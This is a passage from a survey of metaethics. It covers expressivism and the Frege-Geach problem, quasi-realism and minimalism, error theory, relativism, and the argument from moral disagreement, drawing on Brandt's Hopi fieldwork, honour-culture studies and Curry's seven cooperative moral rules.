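|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, Norm A | Open | Open | Open |
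| World 1, Norm B | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| World 2, Norm A | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
| World 2, Norm B | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |

If S(p) stands for the set of pairs that a judgement p leaves open, an argument from p and q to r is valid when every pair in both S(p) and S(q) is also in S(r):

S(p) ∩ S(q) ⊆ S(r)

The two premises together leave open only World 1 with Norm A, and so does the conclusion, so the argument is valid. The factual premise alone is not enough, because it leaves open World 1 with Norm B, where boiling octopuses is not wrong. Geach's argument works the same way. His first line rules out every system of norms that forbids an act but permits getting a little brother to do it. Any remaining system that forbids tormenting the cat must also forbid getting him to torment it.

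The table also shows how the two cooks differ. The first, who believes that octopuses have only reflexes, may accept Norm A but thinks she lives in World 2. The second knows that he lives in World 1 and accepts Norm B, so more evidence about octopuses would not change his mind.

The example simplifies Gibbard's theory of wrongness. In his 1990 version, the norms are about what it is rational to do and feel. An act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks standards whose violation would normally make it rational for the agent to feel guilty and for others to resent her. In 2003 he replaced norms with plans for what to do in every possible situation, but the logic stayed mostly the same.

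A table can show which judgements follow from others, but it does not explain what it is for a person to rule out a pair. Someone could draw up a similar table for a thermometer, which makes no judgements. Gibbard has to identify a state of mind for each set of pairs, and this is difficult even for judgements containing the word "not".

### The missing place for "not"

Nicholas Unwin pointed out that "Jon thinks that boiling octopuses is wrong" has three places for a "not", while "Jon disapproves of boiling octopuses" has only two. The first two columns below show this difference, and the third shows a solution that Schroeder later suggested.

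| Jon's opinion | As disapproval | As "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks that boiling octopuses is wrong | He disapproves of boiling them | He is for blaming people for boiling them |
| He does *not* think that boiling them is wrong | He does *not* disapprove of boiling them | He is *not* for blaming people for boiling them |
| He thinks that boiling them is *not* wrong | ? | He is for *not* blaming people for boiling them |
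| He thinks that *not* boiling them is wrong | He disapproves of *not* boiling them | He is for blaming people for *not* boiling them |

The missing entry cannot be a mere absence of disapproval, because Jon may never have thought about octopuses. It also cannot be disapproval of something else. To see why, suppose that "drinking coffee is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some x, and "not drinking coffee is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some y.

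1. To contradict "drinking coffee is wrong", x would have to be incompatible with drinking coffee.
2. To contradict "not drinking coffee is wrong", y would have to be incompatible with not drinking coffee.
3. So anyone who did x would not be drinking coffee, and anyone who did y would be.
4. So x and y would be incompatible, and it would be inconsistent to disapprove of both.
5. But it is perfectly consistent to think that drinking coffee is not wrong and that not drinking it is not wrong either.

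Expressivists usually fill the gap with a new attitude, such as tolerance. Schroeder objects that this assumes what they need to explain, which is why a person cannot rationally both disapprove of something and tolerate it. It is inconsistent to believe both that grass is green and that it is not, because this means taking one attitude, belief, towards two incompatible claims. That explanation does not cover disapproval and tolerance, which are two different attitudes towards the same thing. He also shows that "and", "every", "possibly" and the past tense create the same kind of gap, and that filling each one with a new attitude soon leads to thousands of attitudes.

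He thinks the problem is that "disapproves of boiling" has too little structure. In his book *Being For* (2008), he adds structure by supposing that all moral sentences express a single attitude, being for, and that "wrong" contributes the idea of blaming. This makes room for the third "not". Being for blaming someone for an act is inconsistent with being for not blaming them for it, just as believing a claim is inconsistent with believing its negation.

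A serious drawback of Schroeder's repair is that it has to treat ordinary beliefs as cases of being for too. Believing that grass is green becomes, roughly, being for proceeding as if grass is green. Schroeder needs this because people also say things like "murder is wrong or murder is fun", which mixes moral and factual claims, and "or" should mean the same there as anywhere else. His theory is the most careful attempt to carry out the expressivists' programme, but he thinks it still has trouble with tense and with words such as "might" and "must", which gives him reason to doubt the programme.

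Woods is more hopeful in *The Frege-Geach Problem*. He replies that we already know of attitudes that clash by their nature, such as approving and disapproving of the same act, and that nobody has convincingly explained why inconsistent beliefs clash either. This is a reasonable defence of tolerance, but a less convincing defence of thousands of attitudes, since we have no independent acquaintance with most of them.

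### What remains unsolved

Gibbard can avoid the negation problem for an imaginary person whose plans cover everything, because anyone with complete plans who does not rule out an act must permit it. But real people's plans have gaps. One cook may have decided that it does not matter whether she boils or grills an octopus, while another has not yet made up his mind. James Dreier pointed out that Gibbard's theory does not easily distinguish her indifference from his indecision. Woods regards this as a problem for further research rather than a refutation.

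Expressivists also need to explain what it is to hope or fear that something is wrong, or to wonder whether it is. A woman who wonders whether eating octopus is wrong does not yet disapprove of it, and she is not merely wondering whether she disapproves. Michael Smith raises a related difficulty about certainty. The same woman might be almost certain that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, but only half convinced that eating octopus is seriously wrong. If moral judgements were desires, their strength could represent either how certain she is or how wrong she thinks the act is, but it is hard to see how it could represent both.

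Cian Dorr argues that expressivists would have a problem even if they had a complete account of meaning. Suppose a diner trusts a restaurant's owner and believes that if boiling octopuses alive is wrong, the restaurant does not do it. She then comes to think that boiling octopuses alive is wrong, and concludes that the restaurant does not do it. This seems like good reasoning. But if her new moral opinion is only a change of attitude, she has formed a belief about what the restaurant does because her attitude changed, which looks like wishful thinking. Some expressivists reply that a solution to the Frege-Geach problem would also show why the inference is rational. Van Roojen doubts this, because logic shows only that certain opinions are inconsistent, not which of them to give up.

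Hybrid theories can avoid many of these problems. On a simple version, "boiling octopuses is wrong" expresses both a belief that the boiling has some property, such as causing needless suffering, and disapproval of whatever has that property. The belief then explains the claim's logical relations to other claims. But if the property varies from speaker to speaker, it is harder to explain how people communicate and disagree. If it is the same for everyone, defenders of the theory have to say which property it is, and a naturalist realist could accept much of the result.

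None of this proves that expressivism is false. Woods rightly distinguishes a problem that expressivists have not solved from one that they cannot solve. But everyday moral talk contains all these constructions, and treating moral sentences as ordinary descriptions accounts for them easily. Expressivism must have large advantages elsewhere to make up for this.

### "It would be wrong even if everyone approved"

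Blackburn denies that expressivism makes morality depend on us. If calling an act wrong only expresses disapproval, it may seem to follow that boiling octopuses would stop being wrong if everyone came to approve of it. But Blackburn says that "boiling octopuses would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is itself a moral claim, and he accepts it.

To assess the claim that boiling octopuses would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, we imagine a world where everybody does approve, and we judge the boiling there by the attitudes we have now, not those we would have if we lived there. The octopuses in that world suffer just as much, so anyone who opposes the boiling because of the suffering will oppose it there too. The claim expresses this opposition, which does not depend on whether people approve of the boiling.

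In Gibbard's terms, one system of norms might forbid boiling any animal that feels pain, whatever people think of it, while another might forbid it only where people disapprove. Someone who accepts the first will say that boiling octopuses would be wrong even if everyone approved. Someone who accepts the second will deny this, and most of us would find her attitude repugnant. Their disagreement over whether wrongness depends on people's attitudes is a moral one, since, as Blackburn puts it, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing."

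Expressivists answer the charge of relativism in a similar way. If two people disagree about boiling octopuses, a relativist may say that each is right by her own standards. An expressivist can reply that calling both opinions true is taking a very permissive moral position, which people who oppose the boiling have no reason to accept.

Many critics think Blackburn has changed the subject. They accept that he can *say* that wrongness does not depend on attitudes, but they want to know whether it really is independent of them, in a sense that is not itself moral. He can answer that wrongness would depend on attitudes only if the boiling's wrongness consisted in our disapproval of it. That view is subjectivism, which expressivists have rejected since Stevenson. They say that attitudes explain what people are doing when they call an act wrong, not what makes it wrong. This distinction seems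 sound, so the simplest version of the charge fails. But the distinction does not satisfy a realist who wants something besides our attitudes to show that the second cook is mistaken. Street also argues that quasi-realists who talk like realists face the same evolutionary challenge as realists.

Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, finds a different gap, which is that Blackburn has not explained what it means to say that an act is wrong because of something. Blackburn treats "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". Even if he can explain the "if" sentence, "because" means more than this. Suppose that utilitarianism is true and that an act is required because it maximises happiness. Then if the act were not required, it would not maximise happiness, but it does not maximise happiness *because* it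 is required.

Berker suggests that expressivists use another sense of "because", the one in "she dislikes him because he lies", which gives the basis of her attitude. On a simple version of this idea, someone who says that boiling octopuses is wrong because it hurts them expresses disapproval based on a belief about their pain. Someone who said that it is wrong because we disapprove of it would express disapproval based on a belief about our attitudes. Few people disapprove of the boiling on that basis, so a quasi-realist could reject the second claim. Berker also raises a problem for his own proposal, but the proposal at least addresses what Blackburn leaves out.

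### Minimalism and what is left of the dispute

Quasi-realists can go further by adopting minimalism about truth, on which to call a claim true is only to assert it again. An expressivist who says that boiling octopuses is wrong can then add that this is true. She can treat "it is a fact that boiling octopuses is wrong" the same way, and perhaps even "boiling octopuses has the property of being wrong". She can also call her moral judgement a belief, if a belief is just whatever state of mind a sentence of this kind expresses.

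Dreier showed that minimalism does not solve the Frege-Geach problem. Some philosophers had hoped it would solve this problem too, since an argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. In Dreier's example, people use "Bob is hiyo" only to greet Bob. We can agree that "it is true that Bob is hiyo" means the same as "Bob is hiyo" and still have no idea what "if Bob is hiyo, he is in Princeton" would mean. Minimalism explains what "true" adds to a sentence we already understand, so expressivists still have to explain the sentence itself.

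Minimalism could also make expressivists indistinguishable from realists. Clark (2013), in *What is the Difference between a Moral Realist and a Moral Anti-realist?*, quotes Dreier's remark that minimalism "sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts". A quasi-realist who accepts minimalism throughout can say that there are moral facts, that we believe in them, and that they hold regardless of what anyone thinks. She would then, by her own account, answer yes to all three questions that define realism.

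Dreier proposed in 2004 that the remaining difference lies in how each side explains moral thought. According to Golub's summary in *metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists refer to moral facts and properties when they explain what it is to have a moral belief, while expressivists refer only to desire-like attitudes. Suppose a diner thinks that boiling octopuses is wrong. A realist says that her thought is about wrongness and represents the boiling as having that property. An expressivist can agree that the boiling *is* wrong, but explains what the diner's thought consists in by describing what the diner opposes or plans to avoid.

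This proposal draws the line in roughly the right place but needs refinement. If the diner thought that eating beans was wrong, there would presumably be no such fact for a realist to mention, so the realist has to rely on the property of wrongness instead. Error theorists are also a difficult case, because they are not expressivists but do not believe in moral facts or properties, and so cannot use them to explain anything. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, calls Dreier's proposal "almost correct" and tries to improve it. Clark prefers to ask whether a philosopher includes anything moral in her account of what exists. This test separates Blackburn from Enoch, but it is less clear where it puts relaxed realists such as Parfit, who deny that moral truths have implications about what exists.

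Dreier later became less insistent on a single answer, and *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) surveys several ways of separating quasi-realists from non-naturalists and concludes that different ones suit different purposes. His original proposal is still useful for the case of the second cook. A quasi-realist and a realist can both say that the cook is mistaken, that his mistake does not depend on anyone's opinion, and even that the octopus matters for its own sake. But the realist has to mention wrongness to explain what it is to think these things, and the quasi-realist does not.

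## Error theory, relativism and the argument from moral disagreement

Realists and quasi-realists can both say that the second cook, who knows the octopus is in agony and boils it anyway, is making a moral mistake. Error theorists deny this because they think nothing is morally wrong. Relativists think whether he is mistaken depends on whose moral standards we apply. Defenders of error theory and relativism often start by observing that moral opinions vary greatly between societies.

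### Error theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares error theorists to atheists. An atheist thinks that someone who says "God loves you" is trying to state a fact, and that the statement is untrue because there is no God. An error theorist thinks that someone who says "tormenting octopuses is wrong" is also trying to state a fact, and that the statement is untrue because there are no moral facts. In his classic 1977 defence of the view, J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be queer, and also argued from the variety of moral codes.

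An error theorist does not think that tormenting octopuses is morally permitted either, since that would also be a moral claim. The practice may still sicken her, and she can campaign for a law against it, as long as she doesn't claim that morality requires the law.

Error theorists disagree about what to do with moral talk. Mackie discussed which rules people would do well to adopt, and subtitled his book *Inventing Right and Wrong*. Richard Garner thinks we should give up moral talk because it inflames conflicts. Richard Joyce proposed in 2001 that we keep it as a useful fiction. A man who wants to get fit may tell himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups, though he knows the exact number doesn't matter, and this keeps him from stopping at thirty. Joyce thinks that telling ourselves "I mustn't steal" can strengthen our resolve in the same way. But a person under strong temptation has a strong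 motive to remember that the rule is a fiction.

The main difficulty for error theory is that accepting it means abandoning some of our firmest opinions because of a philosophical argument. Most people are surer that it is wrong to torment an octopus for fun than they are of any premise about what moral talk presupposes. Error theorists can answer that strong intuitions are sometimes false. For example, many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but nobody counts this as evidence against Newton's prediction that it will travel in a straight line. However, physicists can test that prediction by firing the ball, and error theorists have no comparable test.

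People can also be wrong about what wrongness is but right that it exists. When chemists discovered that there was no such substance as phlogiston, they stopped using the word. But when Einstein showed that whether two events are simultaneous depends on a frame of reference, physicists kept describing events as simultaneous and began to specify the frame. Gilbert Harman thinks we should treat morality much as physicists treated simultaneity.

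### Relativism

On Harman's view, "boiling octopuses is wrong" is short for a claim that it is wrong in relation to some moral framework, and no framework is uniquely correct. People can therefore keep making and debating moral claims, but they should stop assuming that one framework is privileged.

Other relativists explain the origins of frameworks differently. Jesse Prinz traces moral judgements to emotions that people acquire largely from their culture. David Wong thinks there is more than one true morality but that some moralities are inadequate. In a comment printed with Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), he says morality helps people cooperate and gives individuals ideals of a worthwhile life. Several codes might do both well, but a code that set everyone against everyone else would not.

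The best-known objection to relativism is that it implies that the disagreements it set out to explain are not real disagreements. Stevenson saw that treating moral claims as reports of attitudes has the same result. Suppose a cook whose society permits boiling octopuses says that it is not wrong, and a visitor whose society forbids it says that it is. According to relativism, each is right about her own society's standards, and neither contradicts the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that relativists can explain disagreement between people who share standards, since one of them may have misapplied those standards. But relativism's appeal comes from disagreement between people who do not share standards.

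Some relativists reply that the cook and the visitor disagree in attitude, since one opposes what the other accepts. This is the expressivists' explanation, and anyone who adopts it has less reason to insist that moral judgements are beliefs. Other relativists say that the cook and the visitor are discussing a single claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever *assesses* it. By any one person's standards, at most one of them can be right, which restores the contradiction. But each can still see that the other is right by the other's standards, so it is unclear what they gain by arguing.

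For a relativist, "we ought to tolerate other cultures" is true only relative to frameworks that value tolerance, because it is itself a moral claim. Relativism therefore does not recommend tolerance to everyone, as people often assume it does. *How to be a relativist* accepts that many standard objections to tolerant relativism succeed, and defends an intolerant kind. An intolerant relativist agrees that norms are relative but thinks we are sometimes entitled to hold people to norms that do not bind them. She could stop the second cook without claiming that he had any reason of his own to stop. But if he asked what entitled her to interfere, she could cite only her own standards.

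Relativists also need to explain how someone can be right to criticize their own society. If a society's standards are whatever most of its members accept, the first person to object to a popular custom is mistaken by definition. A relativist can avoid this by appealing to the society's deeper commitments, which the custom may violate even if nobody has noticed. This view is better, but it is close to Street's constructivism, with a society in place of an individual.

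### From disagreement to a conclusion about moral facts

The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, because "the same thing is thought bad by one person and good by another". This does not follow, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the earth. Mackie was aware of this problem, and compared two explanations of why moral codes differ: they reflect different ways of life, or they express perceptions, most of them "seriously inadequate and badly distorted", of objective values. He found the first more plausible, and thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

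Philosophers usually read Mackie's argument from disagreement as an inference to the best explanation, which supports a hypothesis by showing that it explains the evidence better than its rivals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People might approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and it might also be objectively good. Mackie has at most shown that we do not need moral facts to explain why moral codes vary, so realists can still defend moral facts on other grounds.

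A stronger argument needs a premise about what we would expect to see if there were moral facts.

1. If there were stance-independent moral facts that people could discover, then people who were well informed, impartial and careful would mostly come to agree about them.
2. Many moral disagreements would persist even among such people.
3. The best explanation is that there are no such facts, or that people cannot discover them.

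Realism does not guarantee moral knowledge, so a realist could accept the second half of the conclusion, but few want to. The realist Russ Shafer-Landau says that a view on which moral facts were beyond our reach would have "about zero appeal".

Most realists therefore deny the second premise, which requires disagreements to be *fundamental*. A disagreement is fundamental if it would survive both sides agreeing on all the relevant non-moral facts and reasoning well and without bias. The first cook boils the octopus only because she thinks it feels nothing, so her disagreement with her customer is not fundamental, though the second cook's might be. Many public disputes resemble the first cook's at least in part. For example, people often disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral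 Psychology*, adds that societies which differ over infanticide may share the principle that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, but apply it to different living conditions.

William Tolhurst argued in 1987 that the argument from moral disagreement needs only imaginary cases. For any moral belief, he claimed, there could be someone who shared all our non-moral beliefs and reasoned as well as we do but believed the opposite. He thought it would follow that no moral belief, as realists understand such beliefs, is justified. He admitted that realists could say this person lacks a special ability to recognise moral truths, but they would then have to explain what that ability is. The argument is more persuasive if such people actually exist.

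### Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt noticed that anthropologists seldom recorded whether a moral difference between two peoples came from different beliefs about the facts. He therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954.

Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as "pets". The children played with them roughly, and few of the birds lived long. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. His informants did not think that animals were incapable of feeling pain or would be rewarded for their suffering in an afterlife. Doris and Stich note that, according to Brandt, the Hopi regarded animals as closer to human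 beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

If Brandt was right, his informants resembled the second cook. They accepted that the bird suffered but did not see this as a reason to stop the children. Brandt warned that the uncertainties of ethnography made it hard to be confident. His evidence came from interviews about one community in the mid-twentieth century. The contrast with white Americans may also have been narrower than it looks, since many of them hunted for sport and most ate animals.

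### Can realists explain the Hopi case?

Realists most often attribute moral disagreement to factual error. Richard Boyd claims that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. Brandt's fieldwork tests this claim directly, because he searched for a factual disagreement that would explain the difference and could not find one. A realist might answer that knowing a bird is in pain is different from vividly appreciating it, and that the informants would have objected if they had paid more attention. But people who often saw children playing with birds were better placed to appreciate the birds' suffering than most Americans were to appreciate what happened in slaughterhouses.

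Bias explains some moral disagreements well. Slave owners had a financial interest in thinking slavery was permissible, and Thomas Nagel and Shafer-Landau both suggest that self-interest is one reason people disagree more about ethics than about other subjects. However, Hopi adults had little to gain from their children's games with animals. Even if everyone who uses animals has an interest in not thinking about their pain, white Americans had that interest too, so it cannot explain why they and the Hopi differed.

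Alternatively, the two groups may have been judging different things. Michele Moody-Adams argues that practices and statements have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. When the informant said that nobody objected, he may have meant only that adults didn't interfere in children's games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* replies that careful interviews can settle such questions, and that if they can't, realists have no evidence of agreement between cultures either.

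Realists can safely use this reply for some words. What counts as an insult, for example, varies from place to place without threatening realism. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, therefore concentrates on "thin" judgements, which say only that something is right, wrong, good or bad, and argues that disagreement about these does not undermine realism either. Realists would take a risk if they said that people were talking past one another even when they called things wrong. Suppose we should interpret each community's moral words so that most of what its members say is true. The Hopi word that we translate as "wrong" might then refer to a property that the children's play lacked, while the American word referred to one that it had. Both groups would be right, as a relativist would say. Dogramaci (2021) criticises Harman and Street for using such a principle to argue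 from disagreement to relativism, and contends that on several attractive theories of how words get their content, moral disagreement has no sceptical consequences.

Fitzpatrick replies that the two sides had not yet reflected enough. He draws on psychological research suggesting that most moral judgements are quick and automatic, and that people pick up many of their norms from those around them without examining those norms. Many realists think the right way to examine them is to seek *reflective equilibrium*, which means adjusting one's general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. If neither the Hopi nor white Americans had done this, their disagreement does not show whether they would still disagree afterwards.

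The Hopi case gives this reply some support. People who think of animals as close to human beings, and who object to tormenting human beings, might well conclude that they should protect the birds. But they could also decide that the resemblance mattered less than they had thought. White Americans might decide that their concern for pet birds was sentimental, given what they ate. Reflective equilibrium requires people to resolve such conflicts but does not specify which belief to give up. Fitzpatrick's argument therefore shows that Brandt did not prove the disagreement fundamental, but it gives us little reason to expect agreement.

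Derek Parfit was more optimistic, because people have only recently begun to pursue moral philosophy without religious constraints. But Brian Leiter points out that philosophers have reflected on their moral views more than almost anyone, and utilitarians and Kantians still disagree. This makes it less convincing that more reflection would resolve moral disagreement, though it does not refute Parfit, who was talking about the long run.

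Some realists concede that certain moral questions have no determinate answer, perhaps because a word like "person" is vague. This is sensible for some hard cases, but it doesn't work well as a reply to Brandt. A realist who thinks it is plainly wrong to torment an octopus for fun can hardly say that there is no fact about whether it is wrong to play with a bird until it dies.

### Honour, omissions and intentions

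One case from the 1950s could be a fluke or a misunderstanding, but in 2008 John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that experiments on honour cultures point to the same conclusion. In an honour culture, a man must answer insults, with violence if necessary, or lose his reputation. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that such a culture persists among white people in the American South, many of whose ancestors were herders from remote parts of Britain. Livestock is easier to steal than crops, so herders beyond the reach of the law needed a reputation for hitting back.

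In a field experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictitious 27-year-old job applicant. In one version, he had killed a man who claimed in a bar to be sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies Nisbett and Cohen rated, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones were, and one southern employer wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in". Southerners were no more sympathetic than northerners to the car thief, so general leniency towards criminals does not explain the result.

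In a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan, an accomplice bumped into white male students in a corridor and called them "asshole". The students gave saliva samples before and after. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85 per cent among insulted southerners and 35 per cent among insulted northerners. Testosterone rose by about 14 per cent among the insulted southerners and 5 per cent among the insulted northerners.

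Doris and Plakias argue that the usual realist explanations of moral disagreement do not fit the one between northerners and southerners over violence in defence of honour. Both groups presumably agree that "asshole" is an insult. A southerner who defends an honour killing in a bar fight need not be biased either, since he may think that any man in the same position could respond in the same way.

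These results are weaker evidence of fundamental disagreement than the Hopi case. A hormonal response is not a moral opinion, and an employer can sympathise with a man who has killed someone while thinking that the killing was wrong. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that northerners and southerners may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of such violence. The surveys are more relevant, because white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts. But a difference in how many people choose the strongest answer does not amount to a conflict between two moral codes.

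*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes the herding explanation and treats honour as a system that regulates competition for prestige. On this account, honour norms differ from liberal ones more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen supposed, which helps Doris and Plakias. But the article recommends pluralism instead of anti-realism, because honour's principles have lasting appeal and seem plausible in some settings. A realist could then say that there are several genuine values, but would still have to explain what decides between them when honour demands a violent response and liberal principles forbid it.

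Doris and Plakias also reported unpublished data on a story in which a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder, so the authorities frame an innocent man. American students of European descent tended to say that this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer. Fitzpatrick points out that both groups seem to value individual liberty and social harmony, since the Chinese students still thought someone was to blame for what happened to the man. C. D. Meyers argued in 2013 that shared values of this kind make such disagreements harmless to realism, but *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a 2023 dissertation, rejects this defence. The defence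 does seem too quick, because agreeing that liberty and harmony both matter does not settle the moral question of whether the authorities may frame the man.

Fraser and Hauser prefer evidence from Mexico. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that people in a rural Maya community in Chiapas did not judge it worse to cause harm than to allow the same harm by failing to act. Urban Maya nearby and Western internet users thought acting was substantially worse. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, which compares Russians with Westerners, found that both groups considered harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. If researchers had studied only these two groups, they might have thought the distinction was universal.

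In a 2016 paper, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared moral judgements in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Whether a person had acted intentionally strongly affected judgements in some societies, including both Western ones, but had little or no effect in others. The societies therefore differed over something that many philosophers consider basic to blame.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, but its strength varied substantially. People were less willing to accept the sacrifice where friends and partners are hard to replace, perhaps because refusing it makes a person seem trustworthy. This explanation fits Mackie's argument because it traces a moral opinion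 to a way of life.

### Disagreement and moral knowledge

Disagreement can threaten moral knowledge even if it does not show that there are no moral facts. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that person is wrong than that you are. She applied this to controversial questions such as capital punishment and meat-eating. Her argument does not require ideal conditions, because two people can be equally well placed to answer a question even if neither is well placed.

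Its scope is limited, however, because almost everyone agrees on some moral claims, such as that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. Opinion on the disputed questions may also be less evenly divided than McGrath assumed. Work by Mark Boespflug (2025), cited in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, indicates that several debates in applied ethics have a clear majority position. If so, someone in the majority may have some reason to think that the dissenters are mistaken.

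A broader argument begins with how people acquire moral beliefs. Suppose a woman from Boston thinks it is wrong to let children play with a bird until it dies, because the adults around her taught her so. If she had grown up among Brandt's informants, the adults there might have taught her the opposite. Even if her belief is true, she seems lucky to hold it. But it is hard to say how easily she could have grown up somewhere else, or whether learning from different adults counts as using the same method. Someone who learns from her parents that the earth is round is lucky in a similar way, though she can check the belief later. The argument is therefore strongest if moral beliefs are harder to check than beliefs like hers.

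### Seven rules in sixty societies

Realists sometimes respond to this evidence by saying that people agree about morality more than they disagree. The most systematic evidence for this comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, who argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predict that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

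To test this prediction, they used an archive of ethnographic writing on 60 societies, which the archive's compilers had chosen to represent the world's main cultural regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 resulting observations, the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

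The study found no society that considered any of the seven bad, though on average it found only 4.4 of them in each society. A rule may be missing from the record only because an ethnographer did not mention it, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the rules.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the work to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs (about 1.6 million words). They then used the earlier human coding to estimate which societies had which rules.

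| Behaviour regarded as good | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, computer | Other 196, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (with generosity, in the computer study) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

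The computer's figures are mostly too high. Among the paragraphs that human coders had read, it flagged 579 as approving of helping kin. The coders had found 138, of which the computer flagged 110. Alfano and colleagues argue that the method probably overcounts by about as much in the other 196 societies, so the true figures there are likely to resemble those from the human coders. That inference is reasonable, but it means the larger study is only a rough check on the smaller one and can't be read as a count of moral rules in 256 societies.

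Counting words also cannot reliably distinguish praise from indifference. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages, they found an account of the !Kung San of southern Africa, who attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. They also found accounts of Bedouin, Greek and Pashtun communities that admire some thefts. They interpret these cases as conflicts between the seven values, not as rejections of any of them. This interpretation fits a cattle thief whom people admire for his courage, but it is less convincing for the San, whose heroes are healers.

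The larger problem is that two societies can approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree deeply. Wong mentions a story in which Confucius says a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should do what is right when that conflicts with obeying his father. Both valued family and presumably property, so the study would have counted them as agreeing. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how societies rank these values, though their impression was that the rankings varied.

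The seven behaviours also omit a great deal, including the treatment of animals. The Hopi, one of the 60 societies, count as support for the theory because five of the seven behaviours appeared in their records, even though Brandt found that they disagreed with white Americans about birds. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of this kind capture the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. It begins instead with lists of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment.

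### Why agreement does not establish realism

Even perfect agreement on the seven rules would not show that they were stance-independent, because the problems that people face together could explain it. Suppose two families want the same fishing spot, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and that losing a fight over it costs 30. If they fight every time and each wins half the fights, each can expect to lose 10 on average:

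½ × 10 + ½ × (−30) = −10

If whoever arrives first keeps the spot, and each family arrives first half the time, each gains 5 on average:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Both families are better off with the rule, so we should not be surprised if societies that had no contact with each other adopted similar rules and taught their children that breaking them was wrong. This explanation refers to fish, injuries and learning, but not to any fact that taking someone else's fishing spot is wrong. An error theorist, a constructivist, an expressivist or a relativist like Wong can accept it in full.

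Agreement can have other causes too. Fitzpatrick notes that globalisation may reduce moral diversity because one culture comes to dominate others, which would not be evidence that people were discovering the truth. Agreement supports realism only if it depends on the moral facts, as agreement about the shape of the earth depends on its shape.

Naturalists can reply, as they do to Harman's argument about the burning cat, that if being good *is* promoting cooperation, an explanation in terms of cooperation is already an explanation in terms of goodness. But this identity needs its own argument, as the list of seven rules shows. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity and favouring one's own group as a form of helping it. No society in the study considered it bad to respect superiors, yet few realists would conclude that obedience is a stance-independent duty. A realist who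 accepts some of the rules and rejects others is relying on something besides the fact that people everywhere approve of them.

An explanation based on cooperation also predicts that moral agreement should be weakest about how to treat those who cannot reciprocate, such as animals. A neighbour can return a favour, retaliate for a theft or refuse to share her catch next time, but a captive bird or octopus can do none of these things. People who live together therefore need rules about one another's fishing spots much more urgently than rules about animals, and societies can get by with very different views about whether an animal's pain matters.

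## Does the evolution of moral judgement undermine realism?

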